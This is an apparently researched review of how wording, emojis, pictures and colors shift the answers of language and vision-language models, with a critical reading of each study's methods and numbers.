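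Wording effects also appear in questions unlike the classic problems. Zhang and colleagues found them in high-stakes advice. In *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine, finance and instructions to robots, models that answered a question correctly could fail when its framing changed. Neither study tests a choice between a sure option and a gamble, but both make it unlikely that models are sensitive to wording only when they recognize a famous experiment.

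Six models showed large framing gaps in scenarios about equipment, money and forests with no label to prompt them, which suggests a general sensitivity to framing rather than recall. However, gpt-oss-120B showed almost no gap until the prompt named the experiment, which is more consistent with recall. Both explanations could be right for different models. The six models answered directly, while gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model, and neither study tested the other's models. A general sensitivity is currently the more likely explanation for the six, though recall may make some of their gaps larger or smaller.

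### What a convincing test needs

The first requirement is many new scenarios, because Jev's results on the 30 extra problems show that one or two can't represent the rest. The scenarios should also vary in their numbers and structure, because a story about 600 lost parcels changes only the subject of the disease problem. Keeping them unpublished until the test is over would make it much less likely that a model had trained on them.

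Each topic also needs both a gain and a loss version, as in Chandramouli and Gernand's mirrored scenarios. Pilot runs can help researchers avoid scenarios in which a model always picks the same option.

Researchers should also check whether the model identifies the experiment. They can show it each scenario in a separate conversation and ask what the text resembles, so that the question can't influence its choice. Because this question can lead the model to name an experiment it doesn't recognize, they should include ordinary decision problems that come from no experiment and count how often it names one. If the framing gap is about as large in the scenarios that the model doesn't identify, recall is a poor explanation for the gap. A much smaller gap there would support recall, though the scenarios that the model identifies may differ in other ways too. Adding correct and false labels to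 some of the prompts would help separate the effect of recognition from those other differences, because only the label changes.

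## Positive and negative wording in evaluations and advice

People rarely ask a language model to choose between a sure option and a gamble, and are more likely to ask whether a treatment works, whether an investment is wise or which headphones to buy. In these questions, positive or negative wording can change how the model evaluates a single thing. This is called attribute framing if both wordings state the same fact.

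*Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models* (Flusberg and Holmes, 2024) is an early comparison of models with people. Flusberg and Holmes adapted human experiments on word choice, figurative language and grammar for the leading models of the time. The models showed some of the effects seen in people but not others. Later studies have focused on particular uses of models, such as advice, medical questions and shopping.

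### Advice about uncertain outcomes

Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is considering putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives "a 60% chance that it will lead to a positive financial outcome", and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it will not. Each scenario had versions with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success. The models had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain" when asked whether they recommended the action, and rate its risk from 1 to 5.

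This produced 6,644 complete matched sets, each containing one model's answers to the same scenario and probability under different wordings. The recommendation differed between gain and loss wording in 2,153 of them, or 32.4%. Here is how it changed:

| Under gain wording | Under loss wording | Matched sets |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
| No, or uncertain | Uncertain, or yes | 129 |
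| Yes or no | The opposite | 42 |

Almost all of the changes (98.1%) were therefore to or from "uncertain", and the advice was less favorable under loss wording in at least 92% of them. Counting only reversals between yes and no would have shown an effect in only 0.6% of the sets.

Loss wording also raised the risk rating by an average of 0.285 points, with a 95% interval from 0.259 to 0.311. The increase was 0.535 points when the chance of success was 20%, but only 0.109 points when it was 80%. The loss version mentions an 80% chance of failure in the first case and a 20% chance in the second, so the models may have reacted partly to the size of the number next to the bad outcome.

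To check how much of the change in recommendations was random variation, Zhang and colleagues gave three of the models 32 of the scenarios in more conversational language and ran each prompt three times. Two runs with identical wording disagreed 7.1% of the time, while a run with gain wording and one with loss wording disagreed 34.3% of the time. Chance therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement between gain and loss wording.

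However, all of these runs used a temperature of zero, which makes repeated answers more similar and can magnify a small shift in preference. The 32.4% figure is good evidence that the wording consistently influenced the answers, but it may exaggerate how strongly. The risk ratings shifted more modestly, by about 0.3 points.

GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 63.3% of sets, nearly twice as often as the next highest model, GPT-5 (33.4%). The six models other than GPT-4o-mini averaged about 27%, and Qwen3-VL-235B had the lowest rate (21.6%). The order of the models varied between tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its recommendation more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main test (32.6% vs. 22.8%) but less often in the smaller conversational test (14.1% vs. 32.0%).

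Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, so reasoning didn't remove the effect. A model can easily work out that a 40% chance of failure means a 60% chance of success, but that doesn't settle whether to invest in a friend's startup.

The study's three human raters judged 140 pairs of the models' answers without knowing which wording had produced them, and they saw the probability only in neutral form. They rated answers to loss wording as presenting the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 on a five-point scale) and giving more direct guidance (3.55 against 3.23). This confirms that readers can notice the difference in the models' advice. The study has no human baseline for framing, so it doesn't show how much people's own advice would change if they read the two versions.

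### Patients' questions about treatments

In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, the models had little information besides the stated probability. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also gave models the relevant medical evidence. They took 368 pairs of a treatment and a condition from Cochrane reviews, which collect and assess clinical trials, and inserted each pair into 16 positive and 16 negative question templates, producing 11,776 questions. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and two models trained for medicine, answered them using summaries of the same trials for both wordings. Another model then recorded whether, according to each answer, the treatment raised the medical outcome in question, lowered it, left it the same or had an uncertain effect.

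Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for an answer to a positive question and an answer to its negative counterpart. All eight models differed in the same direction, but the gap of about 4 points is far smaller than the 27 points in Zhang and colleagues' repeated-run test. The evidence in the prompt may have made the models' conclusions more consistent. The two studies also differ in their models, temperature settings and measures of agreement, so this comparison can't establish the reason.

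Yun and colleagues repeated only the positive questions. If negative questions produce more varied answers, agreement would fall even without a consistent shift toward negative conclusions. Repeating the negative questions too would have distinguished greater variation from a consistent shift.

Agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7% in four-turn conversations, a larger gap than in single questions, where it fell from 75.4% to 72.4%. But the two versions of each conversation differed in more than the wording of a question. In the positive version, the user mentions a friend's success and favorable testimonials, then thanks the model for recommending the treatment. In the negative version, the friend's experience and the testimonials are bad, and the user thanks the model for advising against it. The larger gap could therefore come from sycophancy, models' tendency to agree with their users.

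Many of the single questions also differ in content. A patient who writes "My doctor says X will work for Y" reports a different medical opinion from one whose doctor says it won't. Asking whether a treatment is dangerous differs slightly from asking whether it is safe, and some studies can show that a treatment is good for a condition while others show that it is harmful. "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" come closer to attribute framing, and this pair had the largest effect of any question type, but "how ineffective" still suggests that the user already doubts the treatment.

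Yun and colleagues found no sign that the models were more sensitive to framing when questions used plain language. The gap between framings was 3.6 points for plain-language questions and 4.6 points for technical ones, a difference within the range of chance. They had expected plain language to increase sensitivity because patients with less medical knowledge may phrase questions less precisely.

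### What a shopping agent will pay for positive wording

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the effect of wording as a difference in price. They showed GPT-4o pairs of products with the same price, rating and specifications, and asked which it would recommend to a customer. One description ended with "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". They then raised the price of the product with the "keep it" description until GPT-4o chose it only half the time.

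For headphones, this took a price increase of 22.3%. A pair with the positive sentence could cost about $122 and be chosen as often as a $100 pair with the negative one. For coffee machines, GPT-4o still chose the positively described product more than half the time at a 26% increase, the largest tested.

Replacing a percentage with a fraction or changing a rating's scale was worth almost nothing (0.0% to 0.2% of the price). These changes alter how a number looks but not whether the sentence is about something good or bad. GPT-4o's preference therefore seems to depend on whether the sentence mentions keeping or returning the product, not on format changes in general. Both sentences were in the same prompt, so the model could have compared them and worked out that they describe the same return rate.

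The price increase also depends on how much a model cares about price. Buecheler and colleagues checked this by offering two identical products, one of them 10% more expensive. Here are both results for headphones:

| Model | Price increase that offsets the positive wording | Chose the pricier of two identical products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1% |
| Claude Haiku | 9.3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet | 7.6% | 1% |
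| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0% |
| Jev | 0.0% | 0% |
| Nova Micro | Over 110% | 44% |

Nova Micro chose almost at random between identical products at different prices, so its very large figure mostly reflects indifference to price. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet, Llama and Jev avoided the more expensive product almost every time. The differences among those four are better evidence that some models respond to this wording more than others.

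GPT-4o mini changed its advice more than any other model in Zhang and colleagues' study, but here the positive wording had an effect equivalent to only 1.6% of the price. A model's sensitivity to wording in one task is evidently a poor guide to its sensitivity in another.

The exact percentages are tentative because they come from six pairs of products and one pair of sentences. Rewording the request to the model shifted some of the larger figures by up to about 8 points. Buecheler and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't show whether human shoppers would pay more or less for the same wording.

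### "Improve" instead of "edit"

The verb in an instruction can also be positive or neutral. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026) studied this with people and models in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*. They built on earlier evidence that people tend to solve problems by adding things even when removing something would work as well. In one task, participants received a newspaper article with a summary. Some were told to "edit" or "change" the summary and others to "improve" it. A longer revision counted as adding and a shorter one as subtracting.

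| Participants | Made the summary longer, neutral verb | Made it longer, "improve" |
|---|---|---|
| People, first study | 65.1% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4, first study | 76.5% | 96.5% |
| People, second study | 48.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o, second study | 93.3% | 99.6% |

In the first study, "improve" had a significantly larger effect on GPT-4 than on people, whose increase could have been due to chance. In the second study, which had more participants and used the verb four times instead of twice, the increase for people was clear. People's rate rose by 14 points and GPT-4o's by about 6, but GPT-4o had little room to rise because it already lengthened the summary 93.3% of the time with the neutral verb.

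Uhler and colleagues also asked people and models to make a pattern in a four-by-four grid symmetrical by filling or emptying squares. The verb had no significant effect on either group. It may matter only in tasks involving text, where "improve" and words for adding often occur together. However, GPT-4o again had little room to change because it added squares at least 94% of the time.

This is the best matched human comparison among these studies, since people and models did the same tasks under the same conditions. But it tests something slightly different from framing, because "improve this summary" is a request for a better summary and "edit this summary" only for a different one. A longer summary may well be a sensible response to "improve". GPT-4's longer summaries also followed the instructions better. Summaries had to differ in length from the original by more than 12 words, and the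 share of GPT-4's that did so rose from 18% with "edit" to 67% with "improve".

### Questions with a right answer

When a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether a change in wording makes the model answer wrongly. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models questions about legal problems, personal finance and medical diagnoses. They asked about each case in dozens of ways while keeping the facts the same.

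For example, a user wants to sue a national chain over a store that has closed, and asks how to find out whom to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts", but "consumer" is a tempting wrong answer. Some questions about the category suggest the correct one ("Is this a courts question?") and others suggest the wrong one. Some also begin by stressing a detail that favors one of the categories, such as the user's unhappiness with the store.

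The models averaged 52.4% to 61.0% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, but none of the nine answered every version correctly for even one case.

A model that said "yes" to everything would produce almost the same result, scoring about 50% on average and 0% on complete cases. The versions include negated questions, such as "This is not a courts question, correct?", so "yes" is the right answer about half the time. The models did tend to be more accurate when the right answer was "yes".

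Some answer labels are also debatable. One version's question is whether the case is a courts question "based on" the user's unhappiness with the store. The benchmark counts only "no" as correct because that detail is the wrong reason, but a reader could fairly answer "yes" because the category is right. With about 63 yes-or-no versions per case, a few such questions are enough to bring the score for complete cases to zero.

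The multiple-choice questions provide better evidence. Guessing would give an average of only 25%, and there is no "yes" to favor. If wording had no influence, a model would get every version of a case right or every version wrong, and the two scores below would be about equal:

| Model | Average accuracy | Cases with every version right |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 58.4% | 14.2% |
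| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58.8% | 31.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 60.3% | 30.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 59.7% | 35.2% |

Gemma 3 27B and Phi-4 have nearly the same average, but Phi-4 was consistent and correct across all versions of more than twice as many cases. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones in the same family. The number of cases a model gets fully right depends on the number of versions (about 33 per case), because each additional version is another chance to fail.

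The direction of the models' errors suggests that framing affected their answers. All nine models did better when the question suggested the correct answer (about 70% to 90%) than when it was neutral (55% to 62%). Seven did worse when the question suggested a wrong answer than when it was neutral. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so newer reasoning models might do considerably better.

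Yes-or-no questions can produce apparent framing effects in other tests too. Buecheler and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 admitted 78.0% of imaginary applicants when the prompt was about rejecting them, but 37.5% when it was about admitting them. If the model had to answer yes or no, a general tendency to say "no" could explain the difference even if it evaluated the applicants the same way both times.

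### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

So far, we have treated a changed answer to an equivalent description as a sign of inconsistency. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, argue that this inference is often hasty. Two statements can be logically equivalent, meaning each is true whenever the other is, without being *information equivalent*, because a speaker's choice of one can reveal something that the statement doesn't say.

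The argument needs only basic probability. Suppose a speaker can use wording A or wording B, and is more likely to use A when some condition C is true. Then hearing A makes C more likely than hearing B does:

if *P*(A | C) > *P*(A | not C), then *P*(C | A) > *P*(C | B).

Suppose half of all treatments work better than the usual one, and doctors describe 80% of these better treatments by their survival rate, but only 40% of the worse ones. They describe the rest by their mortality rate. If a doctor mentions survival, the probability that the treatment is better than usual is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or 67%. If the doctor mentions mortality, it is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25%. A patient who doesn't know the usual survival rate can reasonably prefer the treatment described by survival, even when the two descriptions imply the same survival rate.

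Sher and McKenzie found evidence that people choose their words this way. In one experiment, participants rolled a die with black and white sides six times and described the result. They tended to mention the color that had come up more often than expected. When black came up three times, 83% described the result by the number of black rolls if the die had only one black side, compared with 36% if it had five.

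Listeners pick up on this pattern. In another experiment, participants had a full glass of water and an empty glass, and had to pour water from one into the other. Those asked for a "half-empty" glass were more likely to hand over the one that had started full than those asked for a "half-full" glass. In a third experiment, people were more likely to describe a research team by its success rate if they had read that the team was impressive than if they had read that it was incompetent, even though the success rate was the same. Positive wording can therefore act as an implicit recommendation.

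Word order can also carry a hint of this kind. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, discuss the sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math". It states that the two groups are equal, but it makes some people more likely to believe that boys are naturally more talented than if they had read "Boys are just as good as girls at math".

These inferences may cause attribute framing effects as well as accompany them. Two experiments in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2017) suggest that the inferences are enough to produce the effects in people, and that blocking the inferences may block the effects. The usual explanation is instead based on positive and negative associations. *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* (Kreiner and Gamliel) describes a third explanation, that people focus on the side the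 description mentions and neglect the other. The argument from hidden information is also weaker for choices between a sure option and a gamble, where Sher and McKenzie consider their own evidence preliminary.

A language model could respond to wording for any of these reasons. It learns from text by people who choose their words the way Sher and McKenzie describe, so it could learn that people tend to mention failure when they are worried or when a failure rate is unusually high. A user who writes that an investment has a 40% chance of not working out may be looking for a reason to say no. It could then be reasonable to give that user more cautious advice than one who writes that it has a 60% chance of working out, even though the probabilities are equivalent.

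The studies differ in how far they rule this out:

| Study | What the wording could suggest | Could that justify a different answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The user is worried, or the chance of success is unusually low | Yes, because good advice can depend on both |
| Buecheler and colleagues | The seller considers returns worth mentioning | Possibly, though the stated return rates are the same |
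| Uhler and colleagues | The user wants a better text, not just a different one | Yes, because the request itself differs |
| Yun and colleagues | The user, a friend or a doctor doubts the treatment | It could justify different advice, but not a different account of the same trials |
| Kim and colleagues | The user expects a particular answer | No, except where the correct answer is debatable |

The clearest cases are questions about plain numbers, because wording may suggest a speaker's opinion but can't change which of two numbers is larger. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) tested simple comparisons in which the correct answer is "more", "less" or "equal", and found that the wording pushed models toward errors in a particular direction.

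Zhang and colleagues' main result therefore shows that models give different advice when the same probability is worded differently, but not that the difference is always a mistake. Most of the effect disappeared when the prompt stated both probabilities. This fits the inference explanation, because the user no longer chooses which probability to mention, but it fits the attention explanation equally well, because neither probability is left out. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the one-sided wording but telling the model that a coin toss had determined it. The wording would then reveal nothing about the user, so any remaining effect would need an explanation other than inference.

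## Pictures and colors as primes

People rarely attach a picture to a question for no reason, so a picture can hint at the answer, just as a speaker's choice of words can. This makes it harder to interpret experiments that show a model an emotional picture or a color and then ask for a judgment that the image shouldn't affect. If the judgment shifts, the image may have acted as a prime, or the model may have treated it as evidence.

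### A face beside a sentence

Yoshida and colleagues asked four open vision-language models to classify 1,821 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The task needs no picture, but most runs included one: an emoji that matched the correct answer, an emoji that showed the opposite, a neutral emoji, or random noise. Here is how often the models were right:

| Model | No picture | Matching face | Opposing face | Neutral face | Noise |
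|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 90.9% | 99.8% | 16.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |
| Llama 3.2 | 92.1% | 95.0% | 79.6% | 89.0% | 83.6% |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 86.1% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 91.2% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 87.2% | 93.0% | 80.8% | 88.5% | 88.1% |

With an opposing face, Phi-3.5 chose the answer matching the face 83.6% of the time. Its accuracy fell far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the face steered its answers rather than just confusing it. The model was also confident in those answers. The average gap between the probability it gave its answer and its actual accuracy rose from about 2 percentage points without a picture to 66 with an opposing face.

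The opposing face lowered the other three models' accuracy by 3 to 12.5 points compared with no picture. But adding any picture can change accuracy: an image of noise lowered Llama 3.2's by 8.5 points and raised mPLUG-Owl3's by 5.9. The neutral face is a better comparison because it keeps an emoji in the prompt and changes only the expression. Compared with the neutral face, the opposing face lowered the three models' accuracy by 7.7 to 9.4 points, so its effect varied less across models than in the first comparison.

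The facilitation scores, which compare the log-probability of the correct word when the model sees a face with its log-probability when the model sees noise, showed no consistent pattern across models. A matching face made the correct word more likely than noise did in Qwen2.5-VL and Phi-3.5 (0.20 in both), but less likely in mPLUG-Owl3 (−0.20) and Llama 3.2 (−0.83). In Qwen2.5-VL, even the opposing face made the correct word more likely than noise did.

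Part of the inconsistency comes from the noise image. Subtracting one score from the other removes it:

*F*(matching) − *F*(opposing) = ln *P*(target | matching face) − ln *P*(target | opposing face).

The result is positive for all four models: 0.08 for Qwen2.5-VL, 0.38 for mPLUG-Owl3, 0.47 for Llama 3.2 and 2.88 for Phi-3.5. (Qwen2.5-VL's value is too small to rely on, since the average log-probabilities that Yoshida and colleagues list separately show no difference for it.)

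The models were also unlikely to begin their answers with "positive" or "negative". With a matching face, the correct word typically had a probability of about 1 in 400 in Qwen2.5-VL and less than 1 in 100,000 in Llama 3.2. A picture could change such small probabilities just by making another opening phrase more or less likely. Accuracy is more informative here because it compares only the two words.

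### Prime or hint?

In this experiment, the face shows one of the two permitted answers. An emoji next to a sentence also usually comments on it. If a friend texts "great job" with an angry face, a reader who ignores the face will miss the sarcasm. A model whose answer shifts with the face may therefore have learned something sensible about how people use emoji.

Phi-3.5's result looks much more like the use of a hint than like priming. The model classified 90.9% of the sentences correctly without a picture and 16.4% with an opposing face, so the face must have changed its answer from right to wrong on at least 74.5% of the sentences. Most of those can't have been borderline cases. In affective priming experiments on people, a prime of the opposite valence slows the response to a word like *crime*, but it doesn't make people judge crime to be good.

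The smaller losses in the other three models fit either explanation. A face could change the model's judgment only when a sentence was already ambiguous, or the model could be giving the face a little weight as evidence every time. Comparing clear sentences with ambiguous ones would help separate the two explanations, but Yoshida and colleagues report only overall accuracy. They also used just one emoji of each kind, so the effect could depend on those particular drawings.

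Their second task shows that models are sometimes right to use a picture. The models answered 13,307 factual questions, such as what position Roman Turek plays (goaltender). Adding a picture from the Wikipedia article about the subject raised accuracy by 6 to 9 points. A picture of a man in goaltender's equipment, for example, would be good evidence of his position.

To separate the two explanations, researchers can tell the model that a computer picked the face at random, or they can choose a target that has no right answer, so that the picture can't be a clue to it. *Edu-MMBias* (2026) takes the second approach by adapting the affect misattribution procedure, a test in which people see a prime and then judge an unrelated, meaningless image. The model sees one of 1,450 portraits of students, followed by one of 20 gray abstract textures. The researchers first had five models rate the textures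 and dropped any that seemed pleasant or unpleasant by themselves. If the model judges a texture less pleasant after some portraits than after others, the portrait is the likely cause. But both pictures are in the same prompt, so the model could assume that they belong together.

### Kind and selfish pictures before a game

Ong (2026), in *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, used pictures that don't show a possible answer. Six models played the first move of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose C or D without knowing the other's choice:

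- If both choose C, each loses $1.
- If both choose D, each loses $3.
- If they choose differently, the one who chose C loses $5 and the other loses nothing.

In a single round, D is better whatever the other player does, yet two players who choose D both end up worse off than two who choose C. When the game continues, C can be the better choice. The prompt didn't name the game, but it kept the letters C and D, the usual abbreviations for "cooperate" and "defect", so the models may well have recognized it.

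Ong generated 30 pictures of kind, helpful people and 30 of selfish, aggressive ones, and collected 200 choices per picture from each model. The table shows how often the models chose D:

| Model | Kind pictures | Selfish pictures | Shift (points) | Reported *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 63.2% | 73.3% | 10.1 | 1.24 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 29.8% | 38.4% | 8.6 | 1.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.6% | 7.0% | 5.4 | 1.63 |
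| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.7% | 96.7% | 5.0 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.3 | 1.31 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 79.4% | 79.5% | 0.05 | 0.01 |

GPT-4o's *d* of 1.31 would count as very large in psychology, but it reflects a shift of only 1.3 percentage points. GPT-4o almost always cooperated, so its results hardly varied from picture to picture. Per 200 choices, it defected 0.63 times on average with kind pictures (standard deviation 1.10) and 3.21 times with selfish ones (standard deviation 3.75). Dividing the difference of 2.58 by such a small standard deviation gives a large *d*. Pixtral's shift was nearly eight times as big, but its *d* was slightly smaller because its choices varied much more between pictures.

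(The printed values of *d* are also about 1.4 times what the usual formula gives for these averages and standard deviations. For GPT-4o, that formula gives about 0.93.)

Selfish pictures multiplied GPT-4o's odds of defecting by about 5, compared with 1.5 for Qwen, so GPT-4o's small shift in percentage points doesn't prove that it is less sensitive to the pictures. GPT-4o defected only 0.3% of the time with kind pictures, which left little room for it to cooperate more. The small shift does mean that the pictures would rarely have changed what GPT-4o did.

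Based on the variation between pictures, the 95% interval for LLaMA 3.2's shift runs from roughly −4.5 to +4.5 points. This null result rules out an effect as large as Qwen's, but not one as large as GPT-4o's.

Pixtral's defection rate depended more on whether there was a picture than on what it showed. It defected in 37% of runs without a picture, 63% with kind pictures and 73% with selfish ones. Qwen defected in 40% of runs without a picture, about the same as with selfish ones, so its shift came mostly from the kind pictures. Ong suggests that pictures may distract some models, but the experiment had no neutral pictures or noise images to test this.

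The hint explanation is weaker here than for the emojis, but it still applies. A model could treat the selfish person in the picture as its opponent, and D is a sensible defense against a selfish opponent. The two sets of pictures may also differ in ways unrelated to kindness, such as brightness. The 30 pictures in a set aren't fully independent, because one of the image generators often reused the same characters and layout, changing only an object, such as replacing money with burgers.

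### Red and green payoff tables

Ong also showed the models the payoffs as a colored table. In one version, the cell for mutual cooperation was green and the cell for mutual defection red. The other version swapped the colors. Each model made 1,000 choices per version:

| Model | Chose D, cooperation in green | Chose D, cooperation in red | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 38.0% | 96.4% | 58.4 |
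| Pixtral 12B | 3.0% | 12.3% | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.3% | 8.2% | 6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 40.8% | 46.3% | 5.5 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 58.2% | 60.0% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.7% | 2.1% | 0.4 |

The last two shifts could be due to chance. Gemini's shift in response to the colors is by far the largest in either of Ong's experiments, although the pictures of people had moved it by only 5 points. Claude did the opposite, responding clearly to the people but not to the colors. These models therefore can't be ranked on a single trait of "susceptibility to visual priming".

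Color is also more likely than a picture of a stranger to work as a hint. The table was part of the task, and in spreadsheets and financial charts green often marks a good result and red a bad one. A green cell can look like a recommendation from whoever made the table, much as "90% success" can sound like one. But the dollar amounts were the same in both versions, so a model that relied on them should not have needed the color.

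With 1,000 choices per version, Ong measured the effect of this pair of tables precisely, but there was only one pair. Other shades or layouts might give different results. A table in purple and orange would show whether the models respond to the meaning of red and green or to any highlighted cell. (Ong tried several ways to remove the effects of the pictures and colors, including an instruction to ignore the image, step-by-step reasoning and masking of image tokens.)

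### Pictures before an investment

*Memory and Generative AI* (Zheng, 2025) is the study that most discourages models from using pictures as hints, because its instructions state that the pictures have no connection to the choice. In its investing task, eight GPT models chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock paid $10 with a probability of 75%, and a bad one with a probability of 25%. The models didn't know which kind they had, but they saw the stock's result after each of six rounds and could learn from it.

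On average, a good stock earns $5 and a bad one loses $5. If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its expected payoff is

5*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 5,

which exceeds the bond's $3 only when *p* is above 80%. A model that maximizes its average payoff would use that rule and ignore the pictures.

Before each choice, the model was shown one of 691 pictures from Google Images, ranging from a marriage proposal to a murder scene, and described the memories it brought to mind. Ten volunteers had rated each picture's valence from −2 to 2. After the choice, the model was told how the stock had done and estimated the probability that it was a good one. Each of the eight models completed the six rounds 100 times, for a total of 4,800 choices.

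Zheng reports that models were 17.7 percentage points more likely to choose the stock after the most positive pictures than after the most negative. This figure is probably a little too high. Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups by valence and estimated that each step up raised the share of stock choices by 1.77 points, then apparently multiplied by ten. But there are only nine steps between the first group and the tenth, which gives 15.9 points. Another passage in the paper gives 17.1. The raw shares were 40% at the negative end and 52% at the positive end, a difference of 12 points. In a separate analysis, positive pictures raised the share by 5.1 points compared with neutral ones and negative pictures lowered it by 6.3, a similar total difference of 11.4 points. Zheng found the same pattern in Claude 3 Haiku and a small Gemini 2.0 model.

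The pictures had no detectable effect on the models' estimates of whether the stock was good. The estimated difference between the most negative and most positive pictures was about 1 point. Zheng concludes that the pictures changed the models' willingness to take risks without changing their beliefs.

That conclusion is less secure because the model gave its estimate only after seeing the stock win or lose $10, which is strong evidence about the stock. A small change in belief at the moment of choice could have disappeared by then. Asking for the estimate before the choice would test this.

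The model's own description of the picture stayed in the conversation, so it was also part of the prime. In one example, a picture of a joyful man with a lot of money led a model to recall Apple's strong share price, and it then bought the stock. In general, more positive pictures led to more positive descriptions. The experiment can't show how much of the shift would remain if the model saw the picture without describing it.

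The effect wasn't limited to pictures about finance, where a description of a booming stock market could still serve as a hint despite the instructions. Each step up in valence raised the share of stock choices by 2.0 points for financial pictures, 2.3 for sports and 3.7 for terrorism, although the last figure comes from only 332 choices. Weather was the only topic without a clear effect. A crying basketball player is no evidence about an unnamed stock, so these results are harder to explain as a search for clues than the emoji results are.

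### Training on cheerful or gloomy text

Zheng explains the shift by associative memory, meaning that a happy picture makes a model more likely to draw on good outcomes from its training data. To test this, Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o-mini further on invented financial news or invented restaurant reviews, either all positive or all negative. The copies then made the same kind of investment choices:

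| Further training | Chose the stock, positive text | Chose the stock, negative text |
|---|---|---|
| Financial news | 65% | 49% |
| Restaurant reviews | 49% | 36% |

The restaurant result is more surprising, since a bad dinner has nothing to do with stocks. However, this part of the study doesn't provide evidence about pictures. OpenAI didn't allow image input for these retrained models, so Zheng used news items and reviews as cues instead.

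These cues didn't work the way the pictures had. The model trained on negative reviews chose the stock 46% of the time with no review beforehand, but only 36% of the time after a *positive* one. Zheng attributes this to interference between competing memories. Zheng also mentions a simpler explanation for the difference between the positively and negatively trained models. A model trained on thousands of cheerful texts may predict a happy ending to any story, including one about a risky investment.

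### Colored words

Color can also affect how a model evaluates a sentence. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, showed four open models pictures of sentences that contained both praise and criticism, such as "The new system is excellent but has terrible design". The baseline version had only black words. In 36 other versions, either the positive or the negative words had one of six colors at one of three strengths. The models classified each sentence as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1).

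The first three columns of numbers cover 100 short sentences with the positive and negative words mixed together. The last two cover 100 longer sentences with all the positive words in one half and all the negative words in the other.

| Model | Largest positive shift | Largest negative shift | Range, short sentences | Range, long sentences | Half that the answer matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
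| Qwen2-VL 7B | +0.42 | −0.48 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Second (100%) |
| IDEFICS2 8B | +0.16 | −0.36 | 0.52 | 0.78 | First (93%) |
| LLaVA Vicuna 7B | +0.06 | −0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 | First (97%) |
| LLaVA Mistral 7B | +0.03 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.00 | Second (100%) |

A shift of +0.42 is large. It could mean 42 of the 100 sentences moved up one step, such as from neutral to positive, or 21 moved up two steps, from negative to positive. But these are the most extreme results among 36 color conditions, so a typical colored sentence would shift less.

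Qwen2-VL's ratings rose the most when the positive words were green or blue and fell the most when the negative words were red. This fits the usual meanings of red and green, but emphasis would explain it equally well. Coloring "excellent" makes it stand out from the black words around it, which could give it more weight whatever the color. The result for blue favors emphasis, since blue has no strong association with approval. Ide and colleagues also found that blue lettering moved words toward "bad" in CLIP, a separate model that places pictures and text in a common space. This is the opposite of the shift that would explain Qwen2-VL's higher ratings with blue.

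In the longer sentences, word position completely outweighed color for two models. Qwen2-VL was the most sensitive to color in short sentences, but in longer ones its answer always matched the second half, whatever the color. Position didn't outweigh color in IDEFICS2, where the range of color effects grew from 0.52 to 0.78. Its answers matched the first half 93% of the time, but if that rate had held in every color condition, color could have moved the average by at most 0.28, so it can't have held in all of them.

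The two LLaVA models could evidently read the positive and negative words, since their answers matched one half of the long sentences at least 97% of the time. Poor reading therefore probably doesn't explain their small color effects, even though they did very badly when Ide and colleagues asked them questions about longer passages in pictures.

Colored words fit the definition of a prime better than emojis do in one respect, because a sentence with both praise and criticism has no obviously correct label and the color may only sway a close decision. But writers also use color to show what matters. An author who prints "excellent" in green may well want readers to form a good impression, so a model that labels the sentence positive hasn't necessarily misread it.

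### The missing human comparison

None of these four studies gave people the same pictures and task as the models. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that vision-language models may share some human cognitive mechanisms, and Ide and colleagues say that people normally treat color as decoration, but neither study tested people. Zheng's ten volunteers rated the pictures but made no investments.

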